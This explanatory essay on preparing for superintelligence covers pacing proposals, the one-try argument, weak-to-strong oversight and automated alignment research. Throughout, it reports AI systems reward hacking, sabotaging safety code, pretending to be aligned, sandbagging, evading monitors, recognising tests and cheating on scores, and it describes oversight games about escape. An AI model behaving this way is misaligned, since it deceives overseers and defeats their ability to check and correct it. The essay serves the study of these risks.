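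The possibility has also become a mainstream research subject. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) has more than twenty authors from competing companies, universities and policy institutes. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent the methods behind current AI, as well as Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Their decision to write a joint paper on the question makes it hard to dismiss as science fiction, but their reputations don't make an explosion more likely. Whether automating AI R&D would trigger one remains an open question.

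### Whether institutions could keep up

Anthropic has written that self-improving systems "could arrive before most institutions are prepared", according to Der Spiegel (2026). If AI progress became three times as fast, AI would advance as much in the two years it took to pass a law as it previously would have in six. The law would then apply to more advanced systems than the ones lawmakers had studied.

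The Riemann proof is a harmless example. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but its rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC in December that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hadn't decided what to do. A prize committee can wait, but a regulator who needed two years to judge whether a model was safe would by then have several newer models to judge.

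Institutions can move faster when they have to. The volunteers checked the proof in only a day because they had spent years building the tools and vetting the statement before anyone had a proof. This supports the fifth premise, that people can usefully prepare early, at least where they know what they will have to check.

Safety research may have more trouble keeping up. Pachocki expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable, partly because models are getting better at detecting when someone is testing them. He thinks AI will help with alignment and monitoring, but probably won't speed them up enough to match a possible acceleration in training. If automation made research on new models ten times as fast but safety research only three times as fast, each new generation would get less than a third as much safety work as it does now.

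### Objections

As the computer scientist Cal Newport points out, nobody knows how to build a superintelligence. He objects that people who warn about one are therefore reasoning from an assumption. But AI companies don't need to know how to build one in order to automate their research. They only need systems that can do what their researchers do now, and those systems would then look for a way to build a superintelligence.

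Developers have also been poor at predicting what their current methods would produce. Three months before its proof came, Anthropic didn't expect it. OpenAI found that its models gained striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity as they got better at predicting text, and Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance at which prediction scores this would happen. Given such surprises, it isn't safe to assume that superintelligence is far away just because no one knows a route to it. The surprises don't show that it is near either, because the current methods could stop producing unexpected gains.

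Researchers at Forethought object that systems well short of superintelligence could transform society first, so plans that assume today's world may be useless by the time they are needed. A researcher might spend 2027 working without AI help on a way to monitor superintelligence. If AI systems can do a year of such research in a week by 2029, they may redo her work almost immediately. Weaker AI might also help people negotiate agreements, secure computers or notice dangers, which would change what work remains.

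This is a good reason to concentrate on the early stages of the transition rather than plan in detail for its end, but it doesn't justify waiting until AI can do everything. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought's William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, along with many decisions that would be hard to reverse, including those about new weapons, the treatment of digital minds and who controls resources in space. People can't always leave these decisions to a future AI, because some will come before it exists or before anyone has reason to trust it.

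A third objection is the nearsightedness Ord described, which is worst when researchers have nothing to test. Much early alignment work imagined agents built to maximise an explicit goal, but the systems that arrived were language models that learn from human writing. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Someone who had designed safeguards around a predicted order of abilities would probably have got the order wrong.

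Researchers can reduce this problem for the early stages of the transition by experimenting on systems that already do parts of AI research. For example, they can ask an agent to improve a training method, secretly give it a reason to sabotage the work, and see whether reviewers notice. Such experiments help much less with a mature superintelligence, because the systems tested are far weaker.

### What researchers would do differently

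A researcher who accepted the argument might still work mostly with present models, but she would choose different problems. One is how to automate safety research so that it speeds up along with everything else. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in the title of a 2025 essay whether people can do this safely, and a later paper is called *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. Part of the difficulty is that if developers need AI systems to find out how to make AI trustworthy, they have to rely on those systems before they know whether they can trust them.

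Mathematicians escaped this circle because a small, well-understood program could check 17 million lines of Claude's work, so they didn't have to trust Claude. Safety research has no equivalent. Nobody has written a formal statement of what it means for an AI system to be safe, as Mathlib had for the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof of the wrong statement wouldn't show that a system is safe. Researchers can still reduce the problem by asking AI systems for results that people or simpler programs can check, such as a specific flaw in a monitor or code with a proof that it does what its author intended. But knowing whether an AI would deceive them matters most for the work they can't check.

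Another kind of work would help society slow AI development if it needed more time. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement says that the world may need the option to slow down but lacks the tools, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It does not call for an immediate slowdown. One signatory warns that a bad implementation could make things worse.

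In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said that OpenAI would match it. Six days before Amodei's essay appeared, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports.

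After the Riemann proof, Wang urged the industry to leave its "default path" and criticised the idea that superintelligence is inevitable as lazy (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*), and the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*).

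The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. If an adequate monitoring method needs three more years of work and the transition starts in two, a one-year delay could give researchers time to finish it. If the method needs ten years, the same delay may achieve little. If only the most careful companies slowed down, the delay could even be harmful, because it would put less careful companies in the lead.

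On 22 November, Pachocki proposed tying the delay to progress on safety. Developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain level of perplexity until their methods for understanding and monitoring AI reached a concrete milestone, and would then set the next limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman endorsed the idea, but that Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it would apply.

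OpenAI's figures show why Pachocki finds the measure attractive. They are logarithms of perplexity, so lower is better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, so a limit at 0.70 would stop developers before they reach that range.

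However, thezvi points out that the measure covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and could do far more. Its improvement came from training by reward and from learning to reason before answering. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed all that progress. Companies also divide text into pieces differently and test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

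Pachocki allows for this by proposing limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Researchers need to develop those other measurements, agree on a common test and find a way to check that companies aren't secretly training beyond the limit. They can start on all three now, using existing models.

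## Whether safety work on present systems carries over to stronger ones

Researchers preparing for superintelligence still have to run most of their experiments on today's models. How they should divide their effort depends heavily on how much of that work carries over to much stronger systems. Estimates differ mainly because people disagree about whether developers will be able to learn from their mistakes.

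### One critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that developers won't get to learn from the mistake that matters most. The argument of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, runs roughly like this:

1. Developers can safely test a method only on systems too weak to take control from people.
2. A system strong enough to take control differs from those in ways that affect whether the method works.
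3. If the method fails on that system, nobody will be able to correct it.
4. So a method tuned on weak systems has to work the first time on a strong one.

The argument doesn't assume that developers start from nothing, since they may get thousands of tries before this one. It depends most on the second premise. Leaving ten dollars on the counter won't show an employer whether a cashier would steal a million, because a dishonest cashier who expects to be given the keys to the safe has a good reason to leave the ten dollars alone.

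Soares describes another way the second premise could be true, even if the system is neither patient nor deceitful. He expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly start to work in many new areas but its alignment extends to them much less well. Methods that had kept the system behaving well until then would stop working. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

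### The reply from gradual progress

The usual reply is that progress is gradual enough for developers to learn about each generation of models from the one before. A commenter gives a detailed version under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods. The commenter argues that no single new model will suddenly be able to take over, because training is expensive and progress has been smooth, so developers can fail many times and recover. The commenter also argues that an aligned model can help oversee its successor, which will be only slightly smarter than the overseer, and less smart for most of its training. The comment compares this to mathematical induction: if one model is aligned, and each aligned model can align the next, then all later models will be aligned.

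Hubinger agrees that one new model is unlikely to be able to take over the world directly. In the discussion of his essay, he says he worries mainly about sabotage of safety research. A misaligned model that helps design its successor could align the successor with itself instead of with people, so induction from one model to the next would pass on misalignment as reliably as alignment. The first model could leave any takeover to later ones.

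He also argues that progress is exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps growing. Another commenter, who worked on Epoch's capabilities index, replies that whether the gap grows depends on the unit. METR's time horizons grow exponentially, but their logarithm grows linearly, and so does Epoch's index. The difficulty of oversight depends on whether a weaker system can catch a stronger one's mistakes, which researchers can measure directly, and not on the choice of unit.

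| Issue | What the one-try argument has to assume | What the gradual view has to assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the steps | Some step on the way to a system that could take over breaks the methods | Methods that work on one model mostly work on the next |
| Visibility of failures | A misaligned system can behave well until it no longer has to | Failures appear early, in systems too weak to do lasting harm |
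| Developers' response | Developers remove symptoms and miss the cause, or run out of time | Developers find the cause before they build the next model |
| AI overseers | Overseers are too weak, or misaligned themselves | Overseers are trustworthy and strong enough |

Smooth progress isn't enough to show that safety work on present systems will carry over to stronger ones, because a misaligned system that hides its failures can hide them at every step, however small. The argument that we get only one try doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability either, since safeguards can fail suddenly even when progress is gradual.

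### Weak supervisors and strong students

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI found a way to study part of the problem without a superhuman model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out their measure, the performance gap recovered:

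$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover none of it.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. When student and supervisor differed most in size, the median recovery was about 25%, and it rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing, though training a series of models of intermediate size in between helped. Results were worst for predicting which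 chatbot answers people prefer, where students usually recovered about 10% of the gap. This counts against carry-over because developers use such predictions to align their chatbots.

The trend as models grow isn't consistent either, since larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less on chess. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share recovered fell steadily as the gap widened in an image-recognition benchmark. Even if the share stayed constant, the shortfall would grow with the gap. Recovering 80% of a 10-point gap leaves 2 points missing, and 80% of a 40-point gap leaves 8.

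Burns and colleagues point out two ways their experiment may be too easy. Their large models had already trained on plenty of human-level work, whereas nobody has written superhuman work for future models to train on. Future models will also be very good at predicting what a human would say, so they may imitate their supervisors' errors more easily. For the one-try argument, it matters more that the student models in this experiment had no reason to resist. The experiment tests what happens when a supervisor makes honest mistakes, but not what happens when the student tries to exploit them.

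### Overseers against opponents

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, added the opposition. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it, and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. An overseer rated *G* beats an opponent rated *H* with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

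A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. For each game, the researchers measured how skill at overseeing and skill at evading oversight rose with a model's general ability, using ratings from a public chatbot leaderboard to measure general ability. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability, allowing for a chain of intermediate overseers where that helped.

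| Game | What the opponent tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Talk a judge into the wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide that it is the killer in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but 51.7% is hardly a success when a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. It is more encouraging that stronger models were better judges but not more persuasive debaters. In the code game, attackers gained more from general ability than defenders did, but this was because they wrote working flaws more often, not because they hid them better.

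The chain of overseers expresses the gradual view in numbers. Suppose that skill at both roles rises point for point with general ability, and that developers have to bridge a gap of 400 points. They can do so in one step or in two steps of 200, both of which have to succeed.

| Overseer's advantage against an equally able opponent | One step | Two steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9% | 6% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% |
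| 800 points | 91% | 94% |

Increasing capability in small steps helps only if overseeing a system is easier than evading oversight. Otherwise, each extra step gives the system another chance to evade. The gradual approach therefore requires tasks in which checking is much easier than cheating, as it is for mathematical proofs in Lean. It also requires a very low failure rate at each step. If each step carries a 10% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control falls below half after seven steps. With a 1% chance, this takes 69 steps.

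The estimates are rough because the models were role-playing, the games were simple, and a real opponent might be more or less determined than one following a prompt. I trust the condition under which chains work far more than any of the four percentages.

### What cheating taught a model

An Anthropic study from November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, shows how a small fault in a model's behavior can lead to others. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then used rewards to train it on real coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to be aligned and sabotaging code for safety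 research.

Ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

Both sides can cite this result. Researchers learned about a cause of misalignment from a harmless model, and the lesson looks general enough to help with stronger ones. OpenAI later suspected that training had reinforced the cheating that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. But the researchers' ordinary safety training had also produced a model that looked fixed when tested only in conversation.

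### Fixes found by AI researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a test of whether AI can do some alignment work itself. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance gap between the two models in seven days. The copies recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. Anthropic then tested directly whether the method carried over to Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model, and found no statistically significant improvement, though it notes that it tried only one idea with a simple scoring method.

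*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported better results in August. For each of ten alignment failures, teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for a small model, tried them and built on what worked. Each method's score was based on how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The score was a geometric average over three to five benchmarks, so that no benchmark could be neglected. The researchers then applied a leading method for each failure to a larger model.

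| Alignment failure | Gap closed on the small model | Size of the larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception under pressure | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2 times |
| Giving in to jailbreaks | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violations | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Unsupported claims | 40% | 2.7 times |
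| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2 times |
| Agreeing with users' errors | 26% | 2 times |

All ten methods also improved the larger models on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. These methods worked on the first try, as developers will need them to if the one-try argument is right. But even the largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was far less capable than Claude. Together, the two studies suggest that methods often still work on slightly stronger models, but the one attempt to apply them to a much stronger model failed.

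The fixes lowered the instruction-following scores of all ten small models, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check for lost abilities missed this because its samples were too small to distinguish such a drop from chance. The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by luck.

In a further experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training reached 72%. The gradual view relies on weaker models aligning stronger ones in this way. However, the two models were only two points apart on Epoch's index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. Sonnet 5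 also tried more than 50 solutions and kept the best, so it didn't succeed on the first try.

All of this work depended on having a benchmark for the failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that some failures have none because they are new or were too rare in weaker models. They also acknowledge that they didn't test whether the gains survive long training by reward on other tasks. Testing models one at a time can also miss what happens when they work together. In another study, summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of agents found more effective solutions than individual agents but were less aligned.

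### Astra and its successor

OpenAI's results for Astra are mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its assigned scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. The more capable model was therefore also better behaved, though a simple version of the one-try argument might suggest the opposite.

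But Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to mention incriminating things in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. Because it was following instructions, this shows that Astra can evade monitoring, not that it is inclined to. That ability still weakens the evidence for its good behaviour, because the monitors that counted the flags may miss more of what Astra does. OpenAI concludes that researchers need ways to check alignment that don't depend on a model's written reasoning.

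A change in design could make that need urgent. Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers several times and so can do more computation between written words. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed, more by the precedent than by Astra itself. If other companies take the technique further, people may be unable to read their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Research on monitoring models' written reasoning could lose most of its value if models stopped writing their reasoning down.

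Less than a month after Astra's launch, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the new model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope, although Astra had improved in this area. The improvement therefore didn't reliably carry over even to the next version. However, OpenAI noticed the problem in time and held the model back, as the gradual view says developers can.

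### Models that know they are being tested

Catching a problem before release depends on tests that reveal how a model will behave afterwards. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported an attempt to train models not to act covertly, for example by withholding information that a user needs. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself reduced covert actions. Some of the thirtyfold reduction may therefore occur only when the models recognise a test.

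Later that month, Anthropic reported that in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. That figure leaves out any suspicion the model didn't express.

Passing safety tests is much weaker evidence that a model is aligned if the model recognises the tests. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is misaligned, and that an aligned model would pass a set of tests 95% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 0.6%. If a misaligned model would usually recognise the tests and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 9.5%. Running more tests of the same kind hardly helps, because a model that recognised the first hundred will probably recognise the next hundred.

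A model can notice a test without being misaligned, just as an honest employee may guess that an odd email is a security drill. But models' ability to notice tests supports the one-try argument where it is strongest, because testers can't safely reproduce a real opportunity to take control. Researchers can make tests more realistic, compare a model's behaviour when it does and doesn't suspect a test, and study what it does in ordinary use.

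### Hubinger and Leike

Two alignment researchers at Anthropic draw different lessons from the record so far. Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned and says that the present level of investment is working. But he expects alignment to become substantially harder once people can no longer check the work themselves and training rewards models more strongly for gaining resources and power. He gives each of the scenarios that worry him less than a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. He reports that Anthropic still relies heavily on people to catch alignment problems.

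Jan Leike, a co-author of the weak-to-strong study, is more hopeful. His January 2026 essay is titled *Alignment is not solved*, but its subtitle adds that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He says it wasn't obvious beforehand that developers could keep language models aligned while greatly increasing reward-based training, which could have produced deceptive agents with goals of their own. Early models trained this way did show worrying signs, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheating on coding tests and o3 often lying.

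Leike and Hubinger agree on more than the titles of their pieces suggest. Neither thinks that alignment is solved or that current models are secretly plotting. Leike gives more weight to developers having already got past one stage that might have gone badly, while Hubinger thinks the hardest stage hasn't started. The evidence from 2026 fits both views, because nearly all of it comes from systems whose work people or other models can still check.

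*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a third view, that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to offset the higher stakes. If a new model misbehaves half as often but can do three times as much damage each time, the expected damage rises by half. Astra fits this pattern, with about half as many serious flags as Sol but a critical level of hacking ability.

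### Which work is likely to last

Some kinds of safety work on present systems carry over to stronger ones much better than others, so a single figure for all of it would be misleading. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Kind of work | Likely carry-over | What could destroy its value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | High | Systems that hide incidents, or a first serious incident that is irreversible |
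| Evaluation science | High for methods, low for particular tests | Models that recognise any test |
| Interpretability | Uncertain, possibly high | New designs whose inner workings the tools can't read |
| Patches to particular models | Low | Retraining, or a new model |

*Incident reporting* depends least on how a model works. A company that has learned to keep records, give outsiders access and pass warnings between teams can do the same for any later system. OpenAI's failure to pass on warnings before the Hugging Face attack would be worth fixing whatever model came next. Incidents also come from real use or accidents, so there is less reason to suspect that the model was behaving well for a test.

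Individual benchmarks quickly stop being useful, as ARC-AGI-3 did in about six months. The lasting part of *evaluation science* is knowledge of how to test: hiding some of the tests from whoever is tuning the model, checking whether the model identifies the situation as a test, and measuring how much a different harness changes the result.

*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model. Because it doesn't rely on behaviour for evidence, it would be especially valuable against a system that behaves well only when watched. The commenter who defends the gradual view says that probes, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, were very successful at spotting deception in models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, though he admits that another popular technique has disappointed people. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that researchers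 build these deliberately flawed models, called model organisms after the fruit flies of biology, to study misalignment where they can measure success. A detector that finds planted faults may still miss faults that arise on their own.

A *patch* is a fix for one model's bad behaviour, such as extra training against a known jailbreak. It protects people now, which may be reason enough to make it, but the developer usually has to repeat the work for the next model. A patch can have negative carry-over if it removes the visible signs of a deeper fault, as ordinary safety training did in the reward-hacking study. An explanation of why a patch works may be more useful for work on later models than the patch itself.

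Researchers could also measure how well safety methods carry over by fixing a method in advance, applying it unchanged to the next, much stronger model, and publishing the result whether or not it worked. Anthropic's failed attempt with Claude Sonnet 4 was roughly a test of this kind. A few dozen more tests, across capability gaps of different sizes, would show how quickly the first-try success rate falls as the gap grows.
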